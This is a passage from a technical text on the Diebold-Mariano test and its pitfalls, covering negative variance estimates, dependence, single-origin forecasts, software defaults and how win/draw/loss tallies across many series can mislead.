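For some kinds of forecast, even a large *T* overstates the evidence. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) argues that when the forecast is a range that the actual value should seldom fall outside, the real sample size is the number of misses. A common loss for such forecasts adds the width of the range to a penalty for each miss. If misses are rare, most differentials reflect only the difference in width, so the test tends to favour the narrower range even if it is too narrow. In a simulation with 250 test points and ranges set at the 1% level, the test favoured the narrower range in 12% of samples.

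### Negative variance estimates

At horizons above 1, the standard formula can produce a negative variance estimate, in which case the test statistic cannot be computed. For example, the first ordering of the twelve differentials gave a variance of −1.79 at *h* = 2.

Deviations from a sample mean always add up to zero. Squaring that sum and dividing by *T* gives

$$\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\hat\gamma_j=0$$

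The estimated autocovariances always sum to a negative number, even if the true ones are zero or positive. The formula adds the first $h-1$ of them at full weight, and in a short sample their sum can be negative enough to outweigh the variance. For independent differentials at a horizon of 6, the estimate averages 43% of the true variance with 16 test points and only 9% with 8, so many individual estimates fall below zero.

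Diebold and Mariano expected negative variance estimates to be rare. Harvey and colleagues (2017) point out that the early simulations covered only forecasts up to two steps ahead. They simulated normally distributed errors for two equally accurate forecasts up to six steps ahead, with 10,000 samples for each combination of horizon and sample size. The table gives the share of negative estimates when the errors had no autocorrelation.

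| Horizon | *T* = 8 | *T* = 16 | *T* = 32 | *T* = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 6.4% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 27.5% | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 35.2% | 17.5% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 42.2% | 21.7% | 8.5% | 1.7% |

Strong autocorrelation lowered these rates, but at a horizon of 6 they were still 36.7% with 8 test points and 12.1% with 16.

Harvey and colleagues cite four published studies that ran the test on fewer than 25 forecasts at horizons of 6 or more. They also ran simulations modelled on a study of euro-area inflation, with 25 forecasts two years ahead and 21 forecasts three years ahead. About 15% of the variance estimates were negative at two years and about a third were negative at three years.

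When the variance estimate is negative, Diebold and Mariano suggested treating it as zero, which makes the statistic infinite and automatically rejects the null hypothesis. A cautious researcher can instead never reject in such cases. The researcher can also replace the negative estimate with the ordinary variance, which leaves out the autocovariances, or with a Bartlett estimate, which cannot be negative. The last option is to use the fixed-*m* test for every sample.

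Harvey and colleagues compared these options at a 10% significance level. The table shows their results for a horizon of 6 with 16 test points. To measure power, they made one forecast's error variance seven times the other's and adjusted the critical values so that every test had a size of exactly 10%.

| Response to a negative estimate | Size, no autocorrelation | Size, strong autocorrelation | Power, no autocorrelation |
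|---|---|---|---|
| Reject automatically | 34.0% | 27.7% | not computed |
| Never reject | 12.3% | 15.6% | 44.1% |
| Use the ordinary variance | 14.5% | 20.8% | 54.5% |
| Switch to Bartlett weights | 19.6% | 21.8% | 50.6% |
| Use the fixed-*m* test throughout | 9.2% | 11.8% | 63.2% |

Automatic rejection is unsafe because it turns a failed calculation into a win or a loss. The fixed-*m* test did best on both size and power, although with 8 test points and strong autocorrelation it needed *m* = 1 to keep its size near 10%. At a horizon of 1, where negative variance estimates cannot occur, the ordinary corrected test is better. With 16 test points, its power was 82%, compared with 65.5% for the fixed-*m* test.

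A published win or draw can therefore depend on a rule hidden in the software. For the twelve differentials at *h* = 2, the rule of never rejecting gives a draw, while each of the other four rules gives A a win.

### Strong dependence and naive benchmarks

Adding test points helps less when the differentials are strongly autocorrelated. Suppose each differential's deviation from the mean is a fraction *ρ* of the previous deviation plus independent noise. The long-run variance is then $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times the ordinary variance, a factor of 3 at *ρ* = 0.5 and 19 at *ρ* = 0.9. An estimate of the mean from a hundred differentials with *ρ* = 0.9 is about as precise as one from five independent differentials.

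As dependence rises, the test first loses power because the mean is more uncertain. When dependence becomes very strong, the estimated variance falls far below the true variance, and false rejections become much more common. Coroneo and Iacone (2025) simulated both effects in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*. Their series was the sum of a constant, a predictor and noise. One method forecast the series using only the predictor, and the other using only the constant. They could adjust the constant to make the methods equally accurate or to give the first an expected squared error lower by 1.

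The table shows how often a 5% test rejected the null hypothesis with 100 test points, Bartlett weights, a bandwidth of 4 and fixed-*b* critical values.

| Autocorrelation of the predictor | Methods equally accurate | One method better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 99.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.75 | 9.8% | 33.6% |
| 0.85 | 17.1% | 18.3% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.1% |
| 0.95 | 44.7% | 41.2% |
| 0.99 | 76.0% | 75.5% |

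When the predictor's autocorrelation was 0.85 or higher, the test rejected about equally often whether or not the methods differed, so a rejection was no evidence of a difference. Part of the loss of power is due to the design, because the differentials also become more variable as the autocorrelation rises. A bandwidth equal to *T* cut the false rejections at 0.9 from 25.9% to 13.6%, but the test then detected the real difference in only 8.4% of samples.

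Strong serial dependence in the loss differential is common when one of the methods is a naive benchmark. A good method adapts to new data, so its errors are fairly short-lived, but a fixed forecast can stay too high for years. Those persistent errors make the loss differential persistent too, so it can be harder to show a significant improvement over a poor benchmark than over a good method.

Coroneo and Iacone found this in forecasts of euro-area inflation for the 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. Method A was a simple autoregression, which predicts inflation from its latest value. One benchmark always forecast 2%, the inflation target, and another forecast average inflation over the past ten years. One quarter ahead, the autoregression had a mean squared error of 0.135, against 1.418 for the 2% forecast and 0.970 for the ten-year average.

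Despite this tenfold gap, A did not beat the 2% forecast at the 5% level in the fixed-*m* test with *m* = 1 or *m* = 2. With *m* = 3 the statistic was 2.56, just above the critical value of 2.45. Larger values of *m* gave clear wins, but Coroneo and Iacone discard those results because the test rejects too often at this level of dependence. A did not beat the ten-year average at the 5% level with any *m* up to 3.

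The differentials between the autoregression and the 2% forecast had a mean of 1.28, a standard deviation of 1.57 and a correlation of 0.86 between neighbours. By a rough calculation, the mean is about 1.5 standard errors from zero if the correlation fades as in the simple pattern above. If A had an advantage of only 0.5 over a better rival, with the same standard deviation but no autocorrelation, the mean would be further from zero, at 2.1 standard errors.

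The draws are partly defensible, although Coroneo and Iacone regard the missing wins as a failure of the test. Inflation was below 2% for much of the period, so the 44 quarters resemble one long episode more than 44 separate trials. The autoregression was much more accurate in that episode, but the data contain little evidence of how the two methods would compare in a decade when inflation stayed near its target.

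Coroneo and Iacone recommend checking the dependence of the differentials before running the Diebold-Mariano test. One way is to use a unit-root test, whose null hypothesis is that shocks to a series never fade. In the inflation data, the unit-root test did not reject this hypothesis for the one-quarter differentials against either benchmark. When that happens, both wins and draws from the Diebold-Mariano test may be unreliable.

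Long financial series can also have long memory, a form of dependence in which autocorrelations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy under Long Memory* (Kruse, Leschinski and Will, 2016) shows that long memory can pass from the forecasts and the target series into the differentials, especially if the forecasts are biased. The ordinary test then rejects a true null hypothesis with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows. In the paper's forecasts of S&P 500 volatility, the improvement from adding a market-based volatility index was significant under the ordinary test but insignificant in most cases under tests designed for long memory.

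### When the better method changes

If one method is more accurate early in the test period and the other is more accurate later, the shift inflates the estimated long-run variance. Suppose A has an advantage of 1 for the first 50 test points and B has the same advantage for the next 50, with independent noise of variance 1 added throughout. With Bartlett weights and a bandwidth of 5, the variance estimate averages about 5.8 instead of 1. The standard error is then 2.4 times too large, and the test almost never rejects.

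*Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* (Harvey, Leybourne and Zu, 2024) corrects this by measuring deviations from a local mean of nearby differentials instead of the overall mean. The numerator is still the mean over the whole period, so the null hypothesis is unchanged. In large samples, the modified test has the size and power that the ordinary test would have with a constant mean. However, the method needs enough data to distinguish a shift in the mean from autocorrelation. If the differentials are persistent but their mean is constant, subtracting a local mean removes some of the dependence that the variance estimate should include, and the test may reject too often.

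The remedies for dependence and for shifts can therefore conflict. A bandwidth equal to *T* limits false rejections under strong dependence, but the variance estimate then includes more of the variation caused by a shift. *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification* (2021) reports simulations of an unstable environment in which one fixed-*b* version of the Diebold-Mariano test never rejected a true null hypothesis, while tests with other standard variance estimators rejected too often. Both kinds of test had less power against small differences than a test whose variance estimate allows the autocovariances to change over time.

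Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed the fluctuation test for researchers more interested in the shift itself than in the average. It compares the forecasts over a window that moves through the sample. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) explains that this test should have more power than the ordinary test when accuracy differs in only part of the sample, and less when the difference is constant. A window covering a tenth of the sample can distort the test's size when data are limited, while longer windows are less sensitive to brief changes. As with the window-based test by Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, a rejection does not necessarily mean that one method wins over the whole series.

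### Forecasts from a single origin

The test assumes that all *T* differentials are at the same horizon, but an evaluation with a single origin gives only one at each horizon from 1 to *H*. Treating these as *H* repeated trials violates the test's assumptions in several ways.

The expected differential usually changes with the horizon. In the euro-area data of Coroneo and Iacone, the autoregression's advantage over the ten-year average fell from 0.835 one quarter ahead to 0.105 six quarters ahead, and at eight quarters the ten-year average was better by 0.121. A series that combines differentials from these horizons therefore does not have a constant mean. Its variance also tends to change, because errors generally grow with the horizon.

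The errors are also correlated in a way the formula does not account for, because each shock affects the errors at all later steps. The error at step 10 includes all the shocks that affected steps 1 to 9, so an early shock can give the same method the smaller error at every later step.

Suppose the series is a random walk, A always forecasts the last known value plus 1, and B always forecasts that value minus 1. By symmetry the two are equally accurate at every horizon under squared error. If $S_h$ is the sum of the first *h* shocks, the differential is

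$$d_h=(S_h+1)^2-(S_h-1)^2=4S_h$$

The differentials are a random walk. If the first few shocks are positive, A will probably look better for most of the stretch. A test that treats 18 such differentials as if they came from one-step forecasts will reject the true null hypothesis well over half the time.

If *h* is set to the longest horizon, so that $h=H=T$, the formula includes all $T-1$ autocovariances, and the estimated variance is exactly zero by the identity given earlier. No other value of *h* is correct either, because the forecasts do not share a single horizon.

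Rolling origins solve the problem by supplying many differentials at one horizon, but they use up data. The test period of an M4 monthly series is 18 months long, which allows 18 forecasts one month ahead but only seven forecasts twelve months ahead. An M4 quarterly series has eight test values, enough for only one forecast eight quarters ahead.

Even with enough origins, testing each horizon separately can give confusing results. *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison* (Quaedvlieg, 2021) therefore proposes tests that consider all horizons together. One example in the paper uses forecasts of production workers' monthly earnings, made 2 to 24 months ahead. It compares direct forecasts, which use a separate model for each horizon, with iterated forecasts, which apply a one-step model repeatedly. The difference was significant at only six of the 23 horizons. Direct forecasts had the lower error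 at most horizons, but iterated forecasts had the lower error at six.

Quaedvlieg's average test takes a weighted average of the differentials across horizons at each origin, then runs a Diebold-Mariano test on those averages. A counts as better if its gains at some horizons outweigh its losses at others, so the result depends on the weights. His stricter uniform test evaluates whether A is better at every horizon, using the smallest of the separate Diebold-Mariano statistics.

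The uniform test as he first proposed it rejects too often. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, traced the error to its critical values, which are computed as if the methods were equally accurate at every horizon. Under that assumption, the smallest of many statistics is usually negative, so the critical value can be very low. But A is also not uniformly better if it ties at one horizon and is far ahead at the others. The smallest statistic then nearly always comes from the tied horizon, where it follows the ordinary normal distribution and easily exceeds a low critical value.

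With ten independent horizons, for instance, the 5% critical value would be −0.65, and the test would wrongly declare A uniformly better 74% of the time. Positive correlation between horizons reduces the problem, but Monschang and colleagues still found severe distortions in simulations with correlated horizons. They propose comparing the smallest statistic with the usual one-sided normal critical value, 1.645 at the 5% level. When they repeated part of Quaedvlieg's analysis, they found that his uniform comparisons of direct and iterated forecasts were statistically invalid.

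Neither test can make up for too few forecast origins. Quaedvlieg notes that errors are correlated across horizons, so doubling the number of horizons need not add as much information as doubling the length of the test period. Extra horizons can even reduce power. In one of his simulations, the variance of the differentials grew with the horizon while their mean stayed the same, and the uniform test rejected less than half as often with 20 horizons as with one. A series with a single origin has only one average across horizons, which is not enough to estimate the variance of that average from that series alone.

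## How many separate tests become a count of wins, draws and losses?

With *N* series, the researcher runs the Diebold-Mariano test once on each and sorts the *N* results into wins, draws and losses. The researcher tests each series separately because a single sequence joining all the loss differentials, though less work to test, rarely meets the test's requirements.

### Why each series gets its own test

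Loss differentials have units, so if we joined those from every series into one sequence, the series with the largest numbers would determine both the mean and its standard error. Within one series, the units don't affect the test, because multiplying every differential by the same positive number changes the mean and its standard error by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. We can therefore compare p-values across series whose losses have different units or scales.

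Scaling the errors removes the units, but the series still behave differently. The test requires a stationary sequence of loss differentials, and when several series are joined into one sequence, the mean and variance can change wherever one series ends and another begins. Joining also places the last differential of one series directly before the first of the next, although the two may be decades apart.

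A single test that pools several series can also miss a reversal on one of them. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting*, compared 17 methods on monthly United States prices for corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton. They used percentage errors to remove the units, then pooled all four crops and all horizons from 1 to 12 months into one test for each pair of methods. In that test, the pretrained model Time-MoE was significantly more accurate at the 1% level than the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the price from the same month a year earlier. On cotton alone, however, the seasonal naive forecast had a lower mean absolute error than Time-MoE (0.109 against 0.115 dollars per pound).

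The same difficulty can arise within a single record of prices. In European day-ahead electricity markets, buyers and sellers bid by about midday in one auction that sets all 24 hourly prices for the next day, so a forecaster makes all 24 forecasts at once from the same information. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices in Europe* (2017) points out that errors within a day will be highly correlated. Lago, Marcjasz and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, add that the hour-by-hour differentials may not be stationary. Both papers recommend treating each hour of the day as its own series, with one forecast per day, always made the same number of hours ahead.

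Separate tests also show where each method does better. Lago and colleagues call this the main advantage of testing each hour separately, since one method may be better overnight and another at the evening peak.

### The procedure

1. Fix the loss, the horizon, the forecast origins, the variance estimator, the significance level and whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. Do this before looking at any results, and use the same choices for every series.
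2. For each series, compute the loss differentials, their mean and the p-value.
3. If the p-value is at or above the significance level, record a draw. If it is below, record a win for A when A has the lower average loss and a loss when B does.
4. Add up the wins, draws and losses, and check that they sum to *N*.

The researcher also needs a rule for series where the test statistic is undefined. This happens when the variance estimate is negative or when the two methods issue identical forecasts, which makes every differential zero and the statistic zero divided by zero. Identical forecasts are clearly a draw. Dropping such series would reduce *N* and raise the percentages of wins and losses.

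### How the level and the direction of the test change the count

Suppose a researcher tests ten series and gets these two-sided p-values:

- On six series A has the lower average loss: 0.003, 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.30 and 0.60.
- On four series B has the lower average loss: 0.008, 0.045, 0.09 and 0.50.

| Significance level | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5% | 3 | 5 | 2 |
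| 1% | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Method A leads 6 to 4 in raw wins. Its lead falls to one series at the 10% and 5% significance levels, and the methods tie at 1%.

A stricter level can turn a win or a loss into a draw, but never a win into a loss. It can still change which method is ahead. If B's p-value of 0.045 were 0.004, the counts at 10% and 5% would stay the same, but at 1% A would have one win and two losses.

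All of this assumes two-sided tests. A one-sided test looks for evidence in one direction only. To test whether A is better, the null hypothesis is that A is equally accurate or worse, and only a large advantage for A rejects it. Because the normal and Student's *t* distributions are symmetric, we can convert the two-sided p-value *p* directly:

$$p_{\text{A better}}=\begin{cases}p/2 & \text{if A has the lower average loss}\\ 1-p/2 & \text{if B has the lower average loss}\end{cases}$$

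The one-sided p-value for A is below 5% exactly when A has the lower average loss and the two-sided *p* is below 10%. The same holds for B. Two one-sided tests at 5%, one for each method, therefore give the same count as one two-sided test at 10%, which in the example is 4 wins, 3 draws and 3 losses. For a normal statistic, the cutoff is 1.645 in each direction instead of the 1.96 used in a two-sided test at 5%.

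Lago and colleagues recommend reporting both one-sided p-values, as is common in electricity price forecasting. Studies on M4 data usually put 2.5% in each tail. A count at the "5%" level therefore requires weaker evidence for a win in electricity price studies than in M4 studies.

Some studies run the one-sided test in only one direction. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices in Europe* tested, for each hour, whether a model with data from the French market was more accurate than one without. This is suitable for testing whether the extra data help, but it cannot separate draws from losses. In the ten-series example, a one-sided 5% test of whether A is more accurate would give four rejections and six non-rejections. Those six include three draws and three series on which B was significantly better.

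### Direction and defaults in software

Researchers must specify the direction of a one-sided test, and the software's labels for it are easy to misread. In *Diebold-Mariano test for predictive accuracy*, Athanasopoulos and Kuroptev document the R function `dm.test`, which takes the errors of method 1 and method 2 and an argument called `alternative`. Setting `alternative` to `"less"` tests whether method 2 is less accurate than method 1, so a small p-value is evidence for method 1, while `"greater"` tests whether method 2 is more accurate.

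The labels make sense if the differential is the loss of method 1 minus the loss of method 2, because `"less"` then means that its mean is below zero. But a researcher who enters A as method 1 and wants to know whether A is more accurate may well choose `"greater"`. That choice swaps wins and losses. In the ten-series example, running two one-sided 5% tests with the labels reversed would give 3 wins and 4 losses instead of 4 wins and 3 losses. The three draws would not change, so the total would still look right.

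The Python library statsmodels lists no such argument for its version of the test. Its differential is the loss of `forecast_a` minus the loss of `forecast_b`, so a negative statistic favours `forecast_a`. A researcher who expects a positive statistic to favour the first forecast will again swap wins and losses.

Published formulas also need checking, because they differ in which model a rejection favours. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices in Europe* and Lago and colleagues both subtract the second model's loss from the first's, but a rejection favours the first model in the 2017 paper and the second under the null hypothesis that Lago and colleagues state. The safest approach is to run a two-sided test and, if it rejects, count the model with the lower average loss as the winner. Running the code on a made-up series where A is clearly better will show whether it records a win for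 A.

The defaults also matter. Both packages default to squared errors and a horizon of 1. For the variance, the R function includes autocovariances up to lag $h-1$, so none at a horizon of 1, and it applies the short-sample correction of Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold. By default, statsmodels uses Bartlett weights with at least as many lags as the cube root of *T*, rounded up. It omits the short-sample correction and uses the normal distribution.

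These differences can change a result. When the twelve differentials from the earlier example are in the order that falls almost steadily from 5 to −2, the R function's defaults give a statistic of 2.24 in absolute value and the same narrow win for A as before. The formula in the statsmodels documentation gives a default of three lags, which results in a statistic of 1.39 and a p-value of about 16%, a draw. With the same values in the alternating order, R again gives 2.24 but statsmodels gives about 4.65. Neither package is consistently stricter, so a tally is hard to reproduce unless the paper states the software and its settings.

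### Two tallies on M4 data

The largest published tallies use data from the M competitions. Li and colleagues forecast from selected seasons of each year and average the results. Their method did best on the 414 hourly series of M4. For forecast steps 33 to 48, their variant of exponential smoothing was significantly better than the ordinary version on 53% of the series and significantly worse on 18%, which gives 221 wins, 118 draws and 75 losses.

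The average errors agree with the count, with a mean scaled error over those steps of 1.303 for the variant and 2.450 for ordinary exponential smoothing. But ordinary exponential smoothing was a weak baseline here. ARIMA, a classical method that forecasts from past values and past errors, scored 1.272 without any subsampling. The 221 wins are good evidence that subsampling helps exponential smoothing on hourly data, but they are not evidence that the variant beats ARIMA.

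In *fETSmcs*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the same counting rule to 95,000 yearly, quarterly and monthly series. Exponential smoothing comes in many forms, which differ in how they treat trend and seasonality. The standard way to choose a form is to fit them all and compare them with an information criterion. Their method A instead predicts the best form from 59 features of the series, using classifiers trained on simulated data. The table shows selected results from both studies, with the new method as A.

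| Method A and data | Number of series | Errors per series | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsampling, hourly, steps 33–48 | 414 | 16 | 53.4% | 28.5% | 18.1% |
| Subsampling, hourly, steps 1–48 | 414 | 48 | 61.4% | 24.6% | 14.0% |
| Subsampling, monthly, steps 1–18 | 50,045 | 18 | 33.3% | 42.3% | 24.5% |
| Feature-based choice, yearly, steps 1–2 | 23,000 | 2 | 1.6% | 96.8% | 1.6% |
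| Feature-based choice, yearly, steps 1–6 | 23,000 | 6 | 16.8% | 67.6% | 15.5% |
| Feature-based choice, quarterly, steps 1–8 | 24,000 | 8 | 17.9% | 64.9% | 17.2% |
| Feature-based choice, monthly, steps 1–18 | 48,000 | 18 | 22.8% | 54.9% | 22.2% |

Qi and colleagues conclude from such figures that their method "significantly outperforms" the standard one over all horizons. For monthly data, their method won on 22.8% of series and lost on 22.2%, a lead of about 290 series out of 48,000. Each win is significant on its own series, but Qi and colleagues did not test the difference between the two percentages. Speed is a better argument for the method. It produced the M4 forecasts in 955 seconds, while the standard approach took 5,782, so it would be useful even if it were only about as accurate.

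Both methods in that study choose from the same list of forms, 15 for seasonal data and six for yearly data. When they choose the same form for a series, the forecasts should be identical, so the series can only be a draw.

The errors in both studies come from a single forecast origin per series, which violates the test's assumptions. The blocks of steps are also very short in some cases. For yearly steps 1 and 2, each test has two differentials. At the default horizon of 1, the corrected statistic is then

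$$DM^{*}=\frac{d_1+d_2}{|d_1-d_2|}$$

and with one degree of freedom the 5% critical value is 12.7. To reach it, the two differentials must have the same sign and the larger can exceed the smaller by at most 17%. Advantages of 1.0 and 1.1 count as a win, while advantages of 100 and 200 count as a draw. With so few errors, a win mostly means that the two differentials happened to be similar.

Both papers instead describe the cutoff as the outer 2.5% tails of a standard normal distribution, which would be 1.96. With that cutoff and two independent, normally distributed differentials per series, equally accurate methods would produce a win or a loss on 30% of series. Qi and colleagues report wins or losses on only 3.2% of series for yearly steps 1 and 2, so they probably used the p-values from the R function, which come from Student's *t* distribution.

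The combined share of wins and losses rises to 7.2% at steps 3 and 4 and to 11.2% at steps 5 and 6, although each test still has two errors. Errors far from the same forecast origin share most of their shocks, so differentials at neighbouring steps tend to be closer in size. That would produce significant results more often at later steps even if neither method gained an advantage.

Li and colleagues observe that their method wins more often at longer horizons and on higher-frequency data. The comparison between frequencies is partly one between sample sizes, because their quarterly blocks have two or three errors per series, their monthly blocks six and their hourly blocks 16. For exponential smoothing, the share of wins is about 3% to 5% on quarterly data, 16% to 29% on monthly data and 45% to 53% on hourly data. Losses are also more common on monthly and hourly data than on quarterly data.

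The loss used in the test is also uncertain. Both studies rank methods by scaled absolute errors, but their descriptions of the tests give only the R function, not the loss chosen. The function's default is squared error. If the tests used that default, the average errors in one table and the wins in the other are based on different losses.

### Hours of the day as separate series

Tallies for electricity prices cover few series, each with many test points. Lago and colleagues recommend a test period of at least a year, which gives 365 or more differentials for each of the 24 hours, and they supply benchmark data with a two-year test period. They also recommend refitting the models every day, as a working forecaster would. The resulting forecasts are rolling-origin forecasts, which each test requires.

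*Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (2018) compares models that treat the prices as one long hourly series with models that treat each hour separately. The first kind includes a model that used the lasso, a form of regression that drops unhelpful predictors. On Belgian prices, this model was significantly better for seven hours and significantly worse for five, and the other 12 hours were draws. No model in the study beat its competitors in all 24 hours, and in most markets even the best models were significantly better only for some.

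The paper presents its counts as a heat map, with one square for each ordered pair of models. A white square means that the first model was significantly better in all 24 hours, and a black square means that it was never significantly better. A black square can mean 24 draws, 24 losses or any mixture of the two. To get the full tally, a reader also has to check the square for the same pair in the opposite order.

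Results can be far more one-sided. *A Comparison of High-Dimensional Variable Selection Procedures for Electricity Spot Price Forecasting* (2026) compared the lasso with the elastic net, a related method less likely to keep only one of several similar predictors. The elastic net was significantly better for 23 hours in the German-Luxembourg price area, 21 in Spain and all 24 in France. The lasso was not significantly better for any hour in these areas, so the remaining hours were draws.

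The 24 hourly tests are correlated because they all cover the same days. A method that handles a cold week or a power plant failure well will gain in many hours at once, so even 24 wins out of 24 are not 24 independent successes. Testing each hour separately removes the correlation within each test but not between tests.

### Counting pairs of models instead of series

The agricultural price study also has a tally, but it counts pairs of models. Wang and Zhang compared each of five pretrained models with 12 other methods, using the pooled errors from all four crops in each of the 60 comparisons. They report that the pretrained models won 59 of the 60 and that 49 of the differences were significant at the 5% level.

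The 59 are raw wins. When significance is taken into account, there are 54 wins and 6 draws at the 10% level, 49 wins and 11 draws at 5%, and 37 wins and 23 draws at 1%, with no losses at any level. The remaining comparison, between the pretrained model Chronos and the naive forecast, is a draw whichever did better. The text gives Chronos a lower average error that is not significant, but the full table of results marks the naive forecast as better.

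The 60 comparisons come from four price series and reuse the same prices and the same five sets of forecasts, so a score of 49 out of 60 does not mean that pretrained models forecast better on 82% of price series. The score also includes easy wins for each pretrained model over weak methods such as Prophet, which had the highest average error of the 17 methods.

The study tests each crop separately when comparing its methods with official forecasts. The US Department of Agriculture publishes these forecasts, which use futures prices to predict the average price over a marketing year. Each test has seven differentials, one for each year of data. Testing all 17 methods on four crops gives 68 comparisons. Five are significant wins over the official forecast at the 5% level and nine at the 10% level, all on wheat.

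A larger improvement did not guarantee a win. On wheat, a neural network's average error was 45% lower than the official forecast's, but the difference was not significant even at the 10% level. The naive forecast's error was 27% lower than the official forecast's, and that difference was significant at the 10% level. With only seven years of data, one unusual harvest can make a large average advantage statistically insignificant.

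Wang and Zhang mark significance only where a method had a lower error than the official forecast, so a reader can count the wins but cannot tell losses from draws. On cotton, for example, every method had at least twice the official error, but the table does not show which of those differences were significant.

### Giving undecided series to the proposed method

dos Santos Neto, Firmino and Ferreira (2026), in *Forecasting Oncology Demand Trends with Boosting-Based Bayesian Conjugate Models*, forecast weekly demand for cancer services at a hospital in Brazil. They had ten series, one per diagnosis, each about 100 weeks long. They compared their proposed model with five others, mainly by how often each predicted the correct direction of change. For the Diebold-Mariano test they used squared errors, so the test did not check whether the differences in direction were significant. Their formula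 also leaves out autocovariances.

For each series, they looked for the model that best predicted direction and also differed significantly in squared error. When the test found no significant difference, a fallback rule favoured the proposed model, except in an exact tie. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since researchers normally have to show that a new method is better. In the ten-series example at the 5% level, if A were the proposed method, the rule would turn its 3 wins, 5 draws and 2 losses into 8 wins and 2 losses. If B were the proposed method, the same p-values would give B 7 wins and A 3.

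The published table lists six wins for the proposed model and four series labelled "Inconclusive", although the text reports seven wins out of ten. One of the six wins, for rectal cancer, has a statistic of −1.70 (negative values favour the proposed model). In a two-sided test with the normal distribution, that gives a p-value of about 9%, which is a win at the 10% level but a draw at the 5% level. The count at the 5% level is therefore five wins and five draws.

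It is also unclear which model each win was against. In the text, dos Santos Neto and colleagues describe the wins as victories over the second-best model, which can differ from series to series, so the tally cannot show how their model compares with any single opponent. The table records a win on the series for cancer of the oropharynx, with a statistic of −10.53. Yet they name that series as one on which their model had larger errors than the naive forecast, as measured by Theil's *U*.

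### Draws that come from random seeds

A table of wins, losses and draws can be made without the Diebold-Mariano test. *Signature-Kernel Based Evaluation Metrics for Robust Probabilistic and Tail-Event Forecasting* (Redhead, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares six pretrained models on up to 48 combinations of dataset and horizon. The models forecast many possible future paths, and the scores measure how well those paths match the actual data. On a score that emphasises unusual paths, the model Sundial had 18 wins, 24 losses and 6 draws.

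To win a combination, a model needed the best average score of all six and a significant lead over the runner-up. If the leading models did not differ significantly, they drew, and the others lost. A model could therefore lose by finishing a close second, as long as the gap was significant. Sundial's 24 losses do not mean that it was worse than any one rival 24 times.

The significance test was a paired *t*-test across random seeds, the numbers used to start a random-number generator. A new seed changes the paths that a model generates, but the test data stay the same. Suppose one model scores 0.10 and another 0.11, where lower is better, and each score varies by about 0.001 from seed to seed. The *t*-test will find a clear winner. But it tests whether the ranking would hold if the models were run again on the same data, while the Diebold-Mariano test assesses whether the ranking might be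 due to chance in the period studied.

The paper's appendix gives a second definition, in which models draw if their scores are within a tolerance of the best. For scores below 1 the tolerance is 0.000001, so models draw only if their scores are practically identical. Even so, on a score for extreme total load, Sundial drew in 15 of 28 combinations and TimesFM in 12. Redhead and colleagues think the likely reason is that some of the test data contained no extreme events for the models to predict.

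## How many of the wins and losses could be due to chance?

Suppose A and B are equally accurate on each of 1,000 series. A two-sided test at the 5% level will reject the null hypothesis on about 50 of them. If these false rejections split evenly between the two directions, the expected tally is 25 wins, 950 draws and 25 losses. Two one-sided tests at 5%, the usual choice in electricity price studies, would double the wins and losses to 50 each.

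These figures assume that the test's size equals its significance level. If autocorrelation or a short test period raises the size to 15%, the same 1,000 series yield 75 wins and 75 losses. A reader who expects 25 of each by chance would then conclude that each method is really better on about 50 series, although neither is better on any.

This ambiguity affects the M4 tally for feature-based exponential smoothing, where the new method won on 22.8% of monthly series and lost on 22.2%. Both figures are about nine times what a correct 5% test would produce by chance. Thousands of the differences could be real, with wins and losses nearly cancelling out, or the test's false positive rate could be far above 5%, which is likely when each series has a single forecast origin. The counts alone don't show which explanation is correct.

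### Subtracting the expected luck

In most collections, the methods are close to equal on some series and clearly different on others, so only the first group can produce false wins. Finance researchers have the same problem when they count skilled fund managers. In *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010) tested 2,076 American funds for alpha, the return left after costs and adjustment for exposure to the market and other common factors. They estimated that 75.4% of the funds had zero alpha, 24.0% had negative alpha and 0.6% had positive alpha.

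Their adjustment starts from the share of true null hypotheses, for which they use a method from Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*. When the null hypothesis is true and the test is correct, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so half of these p-values are above 0.5. Real differences mostly produce small p-values. The large p-values therefore come mainly from true nulls, and we can estimate the share of true nulls by counting the p-values above a threshold $\lambda$ and scaling up:

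$$\hat\pi_0=\frac{\text{number of p-values above }\lambda}{(1-\lambda)\,N}$$

If 350 of 1,000 p-values are above 0.5, the estimated share of series with no true difference, $\hat\pi_0$, is 350/500, or 0.7. At significance level $\alpha$, the expected number of false wins among $N$ series is $N\hat\pi_0\,\alpha/2$, and the expected number of false losses is the same. If the tally at the 5% level is 120 wins, 820 draws and 60 losses, we subtract 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.025 = 17.5 from both the wins and the losses, which leaves 102.5 wins and 42.5 losses.

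The adjustment subtracts the same number from both counts, so A's lead is still 60. Because there are fewer losses than wins, it removes 29% of the losses but only 15% of the wins. Barras and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 75% of funds have zero alpha and only 2% are skilled. At a 10% significance level, 5.6% of all funds would have significantly positive results, but 3.75 percentage points of that would be due to luck, so two thirds of the apparent winners would have no skill.

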